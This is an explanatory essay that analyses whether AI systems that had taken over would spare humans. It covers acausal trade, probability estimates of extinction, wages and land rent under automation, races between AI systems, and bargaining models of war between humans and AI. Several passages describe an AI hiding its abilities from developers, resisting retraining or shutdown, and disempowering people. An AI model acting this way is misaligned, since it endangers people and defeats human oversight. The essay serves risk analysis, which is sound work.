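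An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive in exchange for something it wanted from others. Its spacecraft might eventually meet aliens, or AI systems that aliens had built, and some of these might value human survival. In a comment on Soares's essay, Carl Shulman, another writer on the long-run risks of AI, objected that Soares had left out such trade. He also thought an AI might spare people because it did not know how other powerful beings would react to the killing.

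Soares accepts that an AI might plausibly record people's brains and sell the records to aliens. But he thinks people who ask why an AI would kill them have a different outcome in mind, such as being left alone. Stored records would also suit more buyers. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that an AI would not know in advance whether its customers would be kind or merely curious, and could sell a record to either.

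Greenblatt answered that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something nearly as bad for people as death. He added that keeping people physically alive would take little more than recording them would. The reader on Redwood Research's blog was more doubtful about the customers, because aliens might well be kind in general without minding the loss of humans in particular, especially if a trillion happy beings could live somewhere else instead.

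A more speculative idea is that two parties could trade without making contact. Each predicts what the other would do and acts on that prediction. For example, two prisoners in separate cells might each stay silent because each expects the other to reason the same way. Philosophers and AI researchers call this acausal trade because neither party's action causes the other's.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) argues that people could use such reasoning to protect themselves, and traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. In one version, which Christiano describes in his comments on Soares's essay, a civilisation that has kept control of its AI systems runs simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has defeated its makers. If the simulated AI treats them kindly, the civilisation gives it real resources. An AI that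 really has taken over cannot tell whether it is in such a simulation, so it may treat people kindly in case it is.

A calculation shows what this would require. Suppose that a share *w* of civilisations keep control of their AI systems, and each of these runs *n* simulations. Of all the AI systems that seem to have won, the proportion in simulations is:

wn / (wn + 1 − w)

If half of all civilisations succeed and each runs two simulations, two-thirds of these AI systems are simulated. Now let *c* be the share of resources that an AI gives up by sparing people, and let *r* be the reward in each simulation. If the AI counts every case equally, sparing people is worthwhile when r × wn is greater than c × (1 − w). Each successful civilisation must therefore set aside a total share of its own resources of at least:

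nr = c × (1 − w) / w

If *c* is a billionth and half of all civilisations succeed, each successful civilisation must give up a billionth of its resources. If only one in a million succeeds, that share rises to a thousandth. If one in a billion succeeds, it must give up everything it has. These figures exclude the resources needed to run the simulations.

Soares has argued that decision theory will not save people in this way. The reader on Redwood Research's blog also doubts that it will, and expects that if humanity loses control, its chances were so poor that very few versions of it elsewhere will have kept control, leaving those few with little to bargain with. Defenders of the idea compare it to insurance, which civilisations would want to buy before they knew whether they would succeed. Critics answer that civilisations with good chances would not want to pool their risk with one that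 was likely to fail, just as people would not want to share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker.

Christiano also mentions evidential cooperation, the idea that an agent should be considerate because its choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will be considerate too. Soares writes that this has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely. Greenblatt thinks some beings somewhere would very likely be willing to offer resources in exchange for human survival, but he acknowledges that they might have better uses for those resources and that the AI would have to care about such bargains. Someone could also threaten people to put pressure on others, which would make the threatened people's situation worse.

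### Putting numbers on the guesses

Greenblatt turns these considerations into probabilities, all of which assume that misaligned AI systems have already taken over. In the notes for Redwood Research, he puts the chance that they have at least a small motivation to keep people alive at perhaps 85 per cent. He guesses that in about 20 per cent of cases this would not be enough, because the systems were impatient, locked in an industrial race, or failed to act on the motivation. The chance that a small motivation exists and is sufficient is then:

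0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He rounds this to 70 per cent. He also sees perhaps a 30 per cent chance of a much larger motivation, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. That would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the failure rate from 20 to 15 per cent. The AI systems might also not want rapid industrial growth, which improves people's chances slightly. He arrives at about a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth kills a large proportion of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

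Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from AI systems that actively want to harm people at 4 per cent, and from the takeover itself at 5 per cent. Adding the risk from industrial growth brings the total chance of extinction to about 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds roughly 26 percentage points to expected deaths and brings them to about half of everyone alive.

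These numbers are guesses, because no one has observed an AI takeover. Multiplying them does not make them more reliable. Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent. In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that AI systems themselves care enough at about 35 per cent, and the chance that trade would give them a sufficient incentive at about 75 per cent. The incentive from trade would count only if the AI systems took acausal trade seriously and nobody paid more for some other outcome. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

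1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

This is very close to his original figure, although the two are probably correlated, which would lower it. Much of his optimism therefore depends on payment from beings that nobody has met. Without that payment, a sufficient motivation would exist in only about 28 per cent of cases, even with his original 20 per cent failure rate.

The reader on Redwood Research's blog put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at 10 to 15 per cent at most, including any caring that came from trade. If the chance is 15 per cent and a small motivation still fails to protect people a fifth of the time, it protects them in only 12 per cent of takeovers. After further discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of all people to perhaps 35 per cent, and put the chance that it would cause near-extinction at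 perhaps 25 per cent. Levin's overall estimate of expected deaths is higher still, at about 89 per cent.

Greenblatt does not think that moving from 25 to 90 per cent should change most people's decisions much. He thinks people who survived a takeover would still have lost control over their future, and the AI systems would probably make much worse use of the rest of the universe.

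## How competition in markets and between AI systems raises the cost

Greenblatt's probabilities all assume that an AI takeover has already succeeded. People could lose land and energy much earlier, just by being outbid. If several firms, countries or AI systems own automated industry and compete, each also gives up more by sparing people than a single owner in full control would.

### Why gains from trade need not pay for food

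Economists' standard answer to the fear that machines will leave people with no work is the principle of comparative advantage. According to this principle, two parties produce the most if each specialises in whatever it gives up least to make, and both gain from trading afterwards, even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour a robot can assemble 100 circuit boards or clean 20 rooms, while a person can assemble one board or clean two rooms. The robot gives up five boards for each room it cleans, and the person gives up only half a board, so the person should clean. At a price of two boards per room, the person earns four boards an hour instead of making one, and the robot's owner gives up two boards for a clean room instead of five.

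None of this puts a minimum on the wage. If a board sells for ten cents, the person earns 40 cents an hour. The owner will never pay more than five boards per room, so the wage cannot exceed a dollar an hour. If a better robot can clean 40 rooms an hour, the maximum wage drops to 50 cents, although both sides still gain from the trade.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy enough food. Before the Industrial Revolution, starvation put a floor under wages by reducing the number of workers until pay recovered. If AI systems can do every job, the wage floor becomes the cost of running an AI system, which could be far lower than the cost of feeding a person.

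Food also needs land, and nobody can manufacture more of that. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy with one resource in fixed supply, which could be land, minerals or sunlight. Once machines can fully replace workers, output in their model is:

Y = A × (K + L)^α × M^(1 − α)

Here A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and M is the fixed resource, taken here to be land. Machines and workers together receive a share α of all income, and landowners receive the rest. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, and the rent is what one more hectare adds. Dividing one by the other gives:

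rent / wage = ((1 − α) / α) × (K + L) / M

In this equation, better technology raises wages and rents by the same proportion, so it does not change how much land an hour's pay can rent. That amount halves whenever the combined workforce of people and machines doubles.

The table applies this to someone who earns $20,000 a year and whose food takes 0.2 hectares of cropland, close to today's average. Cropland rents for $500 a hectare. Landowners receive a tenth of all income, the share Korinek and Suh use in a simulation. Technology raises output by a further 15 per cent with each doubling of the workforce. The wage, the rent and the 15 per cent are invented.

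| Doublings of the workforce | Yearly wage | Yearly rent for 0.2 hectares | Rent as a share of the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $100 | 0.5% |
| 4 | $26,500 | $2,100 | 8% |
| 6 | $30,500 | $9,800 | 32% |
| 7 | $32,700 | $21,000 | 64% |
| 8 | $35,100 | $45,000 | 128% |

Although the wage rises by three-quarters and this worker can buy more manufactured goods than ever, they can no longer pay for the land that grows their food. Growing food under lamps would only postpone the problem, by roughly three and a half doublings, because the solar panels to power the lamps would cover about a twelfth of today's cropland.

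### Whether wages would fall

How badly people fare in this competition depends on how completely machines can replace them. In Korinek and Suh's model, production needs many different tasks, and automation gradually takes over the simpler ones. Human work stays scarce as long as there is more capital for each task that machines can do than labour for each task that only people can do. Suppose one unit of capital does the work of one person. When machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, human work stays scarce only if there are more than four units of capital per worker. At 95 per cent, there must be more than 19. If investors don't build machines fast enough to keep up with automation, an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra unit of capital, and the wage falls to what that unit earns.

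Korinek and Suh simulated several automation scenarios. With slow automation that never finishes, output and wages both grow by about 2 per cent a year. If machines take over every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If they take five years, wages collapse after about three, while output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. In another scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse but recover from about the ninth year, as investors build enough machines to make workers scarce again.

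A fixed resource makes the outlook worse for workers. When Korinek and Suh add one to the slow case, wages peak after about ten years, and human work stops being scarce after 25. The fixed resource holds back investment in new machines, so automation eventually outpaces that investment, even though people always have some tasks left.

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, objects to how this model sets the wage after full automation. Korinek and Suh fit a production function to today's economy and then change it so that machines can replace workers completely. Trammell points out that many versions of that change fit today's data but lead to very different wages. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a later review, repeats the objection and concludes that full automation would greatly reduce workers' share of income, but that wages could rise or fall.

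Wages could rise if people remained even slightly different from machines. One of Trammell's examples is:

Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

AK is the amount of capital and BL the amount of labour, each adjusted for technology. Machines can produce everything in this economy without people, but adding labour still raises output. With one unit of labour and 100 units of capital, output is 121 and the wage is 11. With 10,000 units of capital, output is 10,201 and the wage is 101. The wage has risen about ninefold, while the workers' share of income has fallen from 9 to 1 per cent.

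Trammell and Korinek also doubt that natural resources will hold growth back much in the foreseeable future, because they now account for less than 5 per cent of income. With a share of 5 per cent, each doubling of the combined workforce lowers wages by only 3.4 per cent if technology stands still. If the workforce doubled every year, productivity growth of about 3.5 per cent a year would keep wages steady. However, if industry cannot easily replace land with machines, the share grows and landowners eventually receive nearly all income.

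These replies are mostly about how much output in general a wage can buy, but wages would still buy less land. In Trammell's example, a thousandfold increase in capital makes an hour's work rent about one-thirtieth as much land. The worker in the table would then spend about 16 per cent of their wage on land for food, up from 0.5 per cent, which would be uncomfortable but not fatal. If machines can replace people completely, the same growth makes an hour's work rent only a thousandth as much land, and the worker starves unless they have another income. A slight human advantage over machines could therefore make a large difference to how much land a wage can rent.

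Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, expects wages to converge on the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. For office jobs, this value can be roughly estimated from Binder's hardware figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where a $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, can replace about 130 workers, or one for every $3,300 of equipment. If the equipment earned back its price each year, the wage would be about $3,300 a year. But the estimate of how much computing power matches a human brain spans four orders of magnitude. If that range is centred on the figure Binder uses, the wage could be anywhere from $33 to $330,000 a year.

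People might also keep jobs because others want a human to do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, if there are enough such jobs, wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. Trammell and Korinek add childcare and sport, and note that total spending on sailboats has not fallen close to zero since motorboats arrived.

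Noahpinion's newsletter post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* also argues, optimistically, that people can keep well-paid work if limits that apply only to AI, such as restrictions on the energy or land that data centres may use, make AI systems too scarce to do that work. That is correct, but good wages would then depend partly on a government reserving resources for people, and the law would protect people more directly than comparative advantage does.

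Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. He expects innovation to keep wages up for some years after full automation, and scarcity to push them down only as technology approaches its physical limits. Industry could run short of land much sooner, since solar panels would cover all of it after only 8.4 doublings.

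### People who live on investments or transfers

People with another income would not starve if wages fell. If the worker in the table owned one hectare, they would collect $225,000 in rent by the last row. Someone with $10,000 in shares could do even better. If they reinvested everything and the holding grew as fast as the workforce, it would be worth $2.56 million after eight doublings, while the land for their food would rent for $45,000. Even small savings would protect people who had them early, left them invested and could enforce their ownership.

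Many people have no such savings. According to Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 per cent own no shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, usually their own homes. An ordinary house is of little use for making robots, and most of its price comes from the building and the neighbourhood. Land might become much more valuable, but few people own a useful amount of it. The price of a median American house can now buy more than 400 acres (160 hectares) of pasture in Montana.

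Governments could support everyone else, though they would first have to change what they tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) note that the usual tax base erodes as labour's share of income falls. A tax on land rent could fill part of the gap without discouraging production, because taxing land does not reduce the amount of it. If landowners received 5 per cent of output in an economy 100 times the size of today's, their rent would be five times the world's current output. A fraction of that would feed everyone, even at very high land prices.

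Trammell expects that most people will eventually live on investments or redistribution. He thinks full automation might even lead to more redistribution, because governments now avoid taxing productive people heavily for fear that they will work less, whereas taxes would not make robots work less.

The money would clearly be there, but it is less certain that people could make sure they kept receiving it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares several schemes by how much control they give citizens. With a universal basic income, the state sends everyone cash and can stop doing so. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, so it can receive dividends even from firms that move abroad. Universal basic capital gives citizens shares directly. The scheme that gives citizens the most control also lets each of them switch off some of the machinery, much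 as workers can now strike.

Trammell and Ho discuss the switch because democracy and the welfare state may have grown partly out of the need for workers. Binder has a similar worry about states. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens leverage over them. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. But Trammell and Ho point out that developed countries pay for the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour has little market value. These payments show that voters will support people who don't work, but today most voters either work or expect to need such support themselves. It is less clear what would happen if almost nobody's work mattered.

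### A scenario in which farms give way to solar panels

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how lawful competition could lead to human extinction without anyone intending it. In the story, language models handle most business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. Some countries give robots legal rights, and by 2030 robots have joined the workforce as legal persons. They soon overtake people in almost every job. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and only a tiny fraction of people still matter economically, as owners of machines.

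In more and more regions, covering fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines then earns more than growing crops, so farming declines. Food supplies shrink, and in some places pollution rises to levels that harm people but not robots. People protest, but they are now a minority of voters as well as of consumers. Machines kill those who turn to violence. Within a few years after the world abandons agriculture, most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects.

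The story is an illustration, and Critch and Tsimerman present it as something people can still prevent. Its dates look too early, since most humanoid robots on sale in 2026 could do little useful work. The story's economics are consistent with the land model, but its outcome also depends on politics. A government that answered to hungry people could ban the conversion of farmland or buy food with taxes on machines. Crops grown under lamps powered by solar panels on about 1 per cent of the land could feed everyone, so the people in the story starve because nobody with power pays for their food. Farmers who owned their fields would also become rich before they went hungry, and could keep some land for themselves.

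The most important step in the scenario is therefore the loss of political power. Critch and Tsimerman cite related work by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) on "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose control of systems they depend on, such as politics, the economy and culture. Binder describes one way this could happen, in which states no longer need their citizens. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, robots gain the vote, but people could lose influence without that if governments depended on the owners of machines for revenue and weapons.

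Data centre operators are the closest current example of industry bidding for resources that people use, since they buy electricity from the same grids as households. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and AI accounted for only part of that. Operators are therefore far from outbidding households worldwide. If data centre demand grew by 15 per cent a year and all other demand by 2 per cent, data centres' share would reach 10 per cent after about 17 years. A large data centre could strain a local grid long before then.

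People are on both sides of this competition, as owners of firms and as members of households. Governments can require data centres to pay for new power lines, refuse them a connection or give homes priority in a shortage. Current disputes over electricity are therefore evidence that industry and households can compete for the same resources, but not that households will inevitably lose.

### What a month's delay loses in a race

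A lone AI could leave people alone and lose very little by doing so. At Ord's rate, a month's delay puts about one part in 66 billion of the reachable universe beyond its grasp. If a rival keeps growing during that month, the AI also falls behind the rival:

size compared with the rival = 2^(−delay / doubling time)

The table assumes that the two were equally large before the delay and that the one that waits stops growing completely.

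| Rival's doubling time | After a one-month delay | After a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 years | 5% smaller | 44% smaller |
| 10 months (growth of 0.8 per year) | 6% smaller | 55% smaller |
| One month | half the size | 1/4,000 of the size |
| Two weeks | less than a quarter of the size | about 1/70 million of the size |

How much this matters depends on what the rivals are competing for. If they have already divided up the galaxies and both keep their word, being smaller for a while does little harm. If each galaxy belongs to whoever arrives first, a fleet that leaves a month after its rival, from the same place and at the same speed, arrives second everywhere. A lone AI would lose a quarter of a galaxy through the same delay, but an AI in this race could lose nearly everything.

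To spare people, industry would usually have to give up only part of its capacity, and the loss relative to a rival that gave up nothing would be the same at any growth rate. Suppose two AI systems each control half the world's land and are about to cover it with solar panels. An AI that put people into enclosed habitats would end up with 1.3 per cent less capacity than its rival. One that left the farms alone would have nearly a third less. One that kept its industry to 1 per cent of its land to preserve nature would have a hundredth of its rival's capacity.

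Competition therefore increases the disadvantage of supporting some forms of survival much more than others. Emulating people would still take only about one part in 37,500 of either system's power, so the systems might do it even in a fierce race, but preserving the living Earth could determine which system wins.

Continually spending a fixed share of output on people sets a competitor back more over time than a single loss. Binder imagines two countries that start out equal and could each grow at 0.8 per year. One reinvests everything, while the other reinvests only half and so grows at 0.4. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second, and after ten years it would produce about 55 times as much if both continued. Binder notes that with returns this high, anyone can overtake a less aggressive investor within a few years.

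Trammell reaches a similar conclusion about private fortunes. Without strong redistribution, he expects nearly everything to end up with those who were rich at the start, saved the most and invested for the long run. Someone who spent a tenth of their income on other people would gradually fall behind. After their rivals' fortunes had doubled 36 times, roughly the growth from covering the land to using the Sun's whole output, the giver would own about a twelfth as much as each rival. That smaller fortune could still support everyone on Earth many times over, provided the richer rivals left it alone.

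Redwood Research claims that even a very small motive to spare people would be enough for AI systems to do so, but it lists an industrial race as one of the exceptions. Greenblatt says this exception applies only if the AI systems cannot coordinate and if sparing people would take a substantial fraction of the resources of any system that tried it alone. Keeping people in enclosed habitats might not take that much, but preserving farmland and the living Earth probably would if the race took place before industry had spread into space.

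Another of Greenblatt's exceptions is impatience, which can make delay a serious loss even for an AI without rivals. He means a system to which a month's delay matters much more than one part in a million. A month's delay would matter by one part in a million to an AI that discounted the future at only 0.0012 per cent a year. Korinek and Suh assume a rate of 4 per cent for the people in their simulations, over 3,000 times as much. The exception could therefore apply to many AI systems that seem patient by human standards.

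Fear of a rival has the same effect as impatience. If each month of waiting brings a 1 per cent chance that someone else will take everything, a month's delay reduces what the AI expects to gain by 1 per cent, about 660 million times the share lost to cosmic expansion. This applies even if no rival exists yet, as long as the AI thinks one might appear.

### Whether rivals could agree to leave people their land

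One reply is that very capable AI systems would see the problem and agree on a limit. If all of them left the farms alone, none would fall behind, and each would lose only what a lone AI loses. To see why they might fail to agree, suppose that farms occupy a third of the land and two equally large AI systems control the rest.

| Who takes the farms | First AI's share of the land | Second AI's share | Do people keep their farms? |
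|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33% | 33% | Yes |
| Only the second | 33% | 67% | No |
| Both, equally | 50% | 50% | No |

An AI that mildly prefers people to survive would spare the farms if it could count on its rival to do the same. If it expects the rival to take them, holding back leaves it with half as much land as the rival and saves nobody. So two systems that both care a little about people could still destroy all the farms because each distrusts the other.

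Voluntary restraint becomes less reliable as the number of AI systems grows. If each of ten systems has an independent 90 per cent chance of leaving the farms alone, there is a 35 per cent chance that all ten will. With a hundred systems, the chance is about three in 100,000. Greenblatt notes that a fast industrial expansion would go ahead even if only some of the AI systems wanted it, unless the systems coordinated or the others fought them.

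The odds are very different for people who live in a habitat, because they need only one willing supporter. If each of ten systems had a 10 per cent chance of caring enough to build and supply a habitat, the chance that at least one would do so would be 65 per cent. The others would still have to leave the habitat alone, but they would have less reason to seize it because it uses far fewer resources than the farms do.

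Rivals could improve these odds by enforcing an agreement, but they would first need to detect violations. Satellites could easily spot solar farms on land reserved for farming. A limit on waste heat would be harder to check because the Earth's temperature reflects only the total, so inspectors would have to measure each plant's energy use. The parties would also have to divide the permitted heat among themselves. Ten systems that agreed to add no more than 1.2 PW in total could each use 120 TW of nuclear power, but any newcomer would want a share too.

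Whether the others could then stop an offender depends on how much it gains before they act. Suppose ten equal AI systems share two-thirds of the land, and one of them seizes all the farms. It then controls 40 per cent of the land, and the other nine, with 60 per cent between them, could still outproduce it if they stayed united. With only two systems, the one that seized the farms would be twice as large as the other, and nobody else could help.

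A rule that preserved the whole living Earth would be harder to enforce, because a violator would gain more and the enforcers would have less industry. If ten systems shared 1 per cent of the land equally and one began to build outside it, it would match the other nine after 3.2 doublings. The nine would have almost four years to respond if industry doubled every 1.2 years, but only about six weeks if it doubled every two weeks. The rule is most fragile in the early years, when people most need it. Enforcement would become much easier once the enforcers had most of their industry in space, because seizing the whole Earth would then add little to an offender's power.

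Binder's doubts about agreements concern a complete ban on automated industry. Even if the United States and China both gave up robots, they would still have to keep every other country from building or importing them. A rule that only reserves land requires much less. Countries could still build robots and grow rich, and the profit from breaking the rule would be limited to what the reserved land could add.

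Korinek and Suh find that slower automation could bring workers significant gains, but that society would give up a growing share of output. The temptation to abandon a general slowdown would therefore grow. If farmland were reserved instead, the temptation to take it for industry would eventually shrink, because the farms would make up a shrinking share of the resources an expanding industry could use.

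Even a stable agreement between AI systems might leave people out. The systems have a reason to respect one another's territory because each can retaliate, but people without factories or weapons could not retaliate. Trammell and Ho describe a similar arrangement among people who own robots, in which the owners pay everyone else an annual sum because each owner will cooperate only with others who pay. Trammell and Ho note that a shock or a new round of bargaining could upset this arrangement, and that they know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

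People would be safer if they still held something that the other parties needed or feared to lose. Voting shares would help as long as courts enforced shareholders' rights, and control over the machines might help even if courts did not. People have to secure these powers while they can still insist on them. Critch and Tsimerman add that any way of preventing these disasters requires someone with the power to do so. If one authority could hold every AI system to a limit, people's safety would depend on who controlled that authority.

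## When competition for resources leads to violence

An AI that wanted people's land or energy could try to take it by force, but fighting destroys factories, power lines and farmland that either side could have used. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) calls this the central puzzle about war, because two sides that can foresee the damage should be able to agree on roughly the division a war would produce and keep what it would have destroyed. Several writers on conflict between people and AI start from his account of why such agreements fail.

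### The bargains that both sides prefer to war

Fearon imagines two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20). Both do better with any split that leaves each with more than $30, such as $50 each.

More generally, let A win a war against B with probability p, and let the war cost them c_A and c_B, measured as shares of what they are disputing. A prefers any share above p − c_A to fighting, and B would rather concede any share below p + c_B than fight. Both therefore prefer peace if:

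p − c_A < A's share < p + c_B

Suppose an AI would beat people nine times in ten, and each side would lose the equivalent of 5 per cent of the disputed resources by going to war. The AI would accept any share above 85 per cent rather than fight, and people would concede any share below 95 per cent. The AI's superior strength explains why people might end up with as little as 5 per cent, but it does not explain why anyone would fight when both sides prefer any split in that range to war.

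The result assumes that neither side likes to gamble, so each is at least as happy with half the prize as with a 50% chance of winning all of it. It also assumes that they can divide the prize as finely as they like.

### Why bargaining can still fail

Fearon gives three reasons why rational opponents might fight instead of settling. They may have private information, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or the prize may be impossible to divide.

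If both people in the $100 example are sure they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can satisfy them both. Comparing what they know could correct this, but both have reasons to mislead. A weak side gains by seeming strong, and a strong side may have to hide how it plans to win. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had about a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not have corrected the Russians, because they had no reason to believe boasts about its army, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it.

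Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) argues that such failures are especially likely between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities. People struggle to measure what these systems can do or interpret how they work, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. An AI would also have a reason to hide its abilities if it expected its developers to restrict it for being dangerous.

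Indivisible prizes are a weaker explanation for violence. Two princes cannot both sit on the Spanish throne, but rivals can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because a lottery settles a dispute only if the loser accepts the result. Land and electricity are easy to divide in any case.

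A commitment problem arises when both sides would gain from an agreement but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it. Fearon compares one form of it to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

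Peace is stable only if the advantage of striking first is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of war. If an AI had a 60 per cent chance of winning when it attacked first and a 45 per cent chance when people attacked first, the advantage would be 0.15. If war cost each side 0.05, the combined costs would be only 0.10, and at least one side would gain from a surprise attack however the resources were divided. Fearon thinks such advantages rarely cause wars by themselves but leave less room for a bargain.

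Concessions create another commitment problem if they make the other side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands, partly because it could not trust him not to use them to demand more. People would face a similar problem if an AI offered to spare farmland in exchange for a desert full of solar panels, because the power from the desert would make the AI's next demand harder to refuse.

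### How fast growth makes promises worthless

A side that is quickly becoming stronger has the same trouble even if nobody gives it anything. Suppose, using invented figures, that people and an AI are dividing resources worth 1 in each of two periods. The AI would win a war 30 per cent of the time in the first period and 90 per cent in the second. The winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 0.05 per period because of the war.

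| What people do | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| Wait, and later get the best terms | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Wait, and later get the worst terms | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

If people fight now, they win 70 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.65 per period after subtracting the resources lost in fighting, or 1.30 over two periods. If they wait, the AI can offer them at most all the resources, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, the AI can get 0.85 by fighting, so it will not leave people more than 0.15. Waiting therefore gives people at most 1.15, so they do better by attacking while they are strong.

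The war gives the AI only 0.50 and reduces the combined total from 2 to 1.80. Both sides would do better if people kept 70 per cent in both periods, which would give people 1.40 and the AI 0.60. But once the AI could get 0.85 by fighting, it would have no reason to settle for the 0.30 it had agreed to. People can foresee this, so they cannot rely on the AI's promise even if it is sincere at the time. Fearon points out that the weakening side fights because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not fear a later attack.

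His own version has endless periods, and the stronger the rising side becomes, the more it demands. The declining side attacks if:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning before and after it grows, c is how much the declining side loses by fighting, whether or not it wins, and δ is how much a period counts compared with the one before. If δ is 0.95 and people would lose as much by fighting as one period's whole prize is worth, a rise in the AI's chances from 30 to 32 per cent is enough to cause war, provided the AI keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. If people kept it all instead, the AI's chances would have to rise to about 42 per cent.

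An industrial explosion could shift power much further than that. If each side's chance of winning matched its share of industry, and people's industry didn't grow, the AI's industry would have to grow 21-fold to raise its chance of winning from 30 to 90 per cent. If the AI's industry doubled every 1.2 years, this would take a little over five years. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to states, which might attack a rival before the rival could build a superintelligence.

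The historical record is less alarming than the formula. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia would soon be too strong for them, which made them more willing to risk war, but Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused it. The model also leaves out allies, voters and the possibility that leaders' forecasts are wrong.

The rising side can sometimes prevent a war by limiting its own strength. If the AI in the example kept its chance of winning at 65 per cent or below, people would lose nothing by waiting, even on the worst terms. The AI would get up to 0.70 in the second period, more than the 0.50 it could expect from a war. Goldstein proposes a cap on improvements in AI capabilities, which could work in this way. People would have to be able to check that the AI was respecting the cap, so he also wants better ways to measure what AI systems can do.

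### Why a cheap promise may not be enough

An AI could promise to keep everyone alive and fed without giving them a share of power. Keeping that promise might take less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually own. People who cared only about surviving might accept the offer.

The AI would gain little by breaking such a promise, but people would have to give up their power before learning whether the AI would keep its word. They could not punish it afterward if it did not. Unless the AI valued keeping its word or someone else could enforce the deal, people's survival would depend on what the AI wanted by then, just as if it had promised nothing.

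In the two-period example, people who fight immediately win 70 per cent of the time. Leaving aside deaths in the war, they should wait only if they think the AI is more than 70 per cent likely to keep its promise. They can't infer that likelihood from how few resources it would take to keep people alive. Someone who expects AI systems to have a little concern for people might put the chance at 90 per cent, while someone who expects complete indifference might put it near zero. If people wait until they would win only 10 per cent of the time, even a promise with a 20 per cent chance of being kept is better than a war.

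*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. For instance, an AI might hand some of its factories to a separate system it had designed to honour an agreement. People would have to verify that the system worked as the AI claimed, and another advanced AI might find that much easier than they would. These methods could therefore help AIs trust one another without helping people trust AIs.

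### Property and contracts for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose using the law to make peace more valuable. Goldstein also wrote the paper on war between AI and humanity. Salib and Goldstein model all humans as one player and all AIs as another, and each player can attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so switching off or retraining an AI counts.

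| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore the humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack, and each gets 1,000 when it could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each make their own best choice end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

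Salib and Goldstein think that present law pushes people and AIs toward conflict by treating an AI as its developer's property. If an AI's goals match the developer's by only 40 per cent, the developer will want to replace it with one whose goals match by 80 per cent. The AI then has a reason to resist and, because governments would support the developer, to disempower everyone who might help the developer. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, since it already expects the developer to switch it off.

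A right not to be deleted or reprogrammed would not reliably solve this, because the result depends on the exact payoffs. Suppose the law made humans treat obedient AIs better, which lowered the humans' payoff by 1,500 and gave the AIs 1,500. The AIs would obey, since attacking would bring them only 1,000. Humans would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if attacking a peaceful opponent brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give AIs the necessary 1,000 and still have more than 3,000 left. Humans could also withdraw the right later, and would be tempted to do so if they saw the AIs growing stronger.

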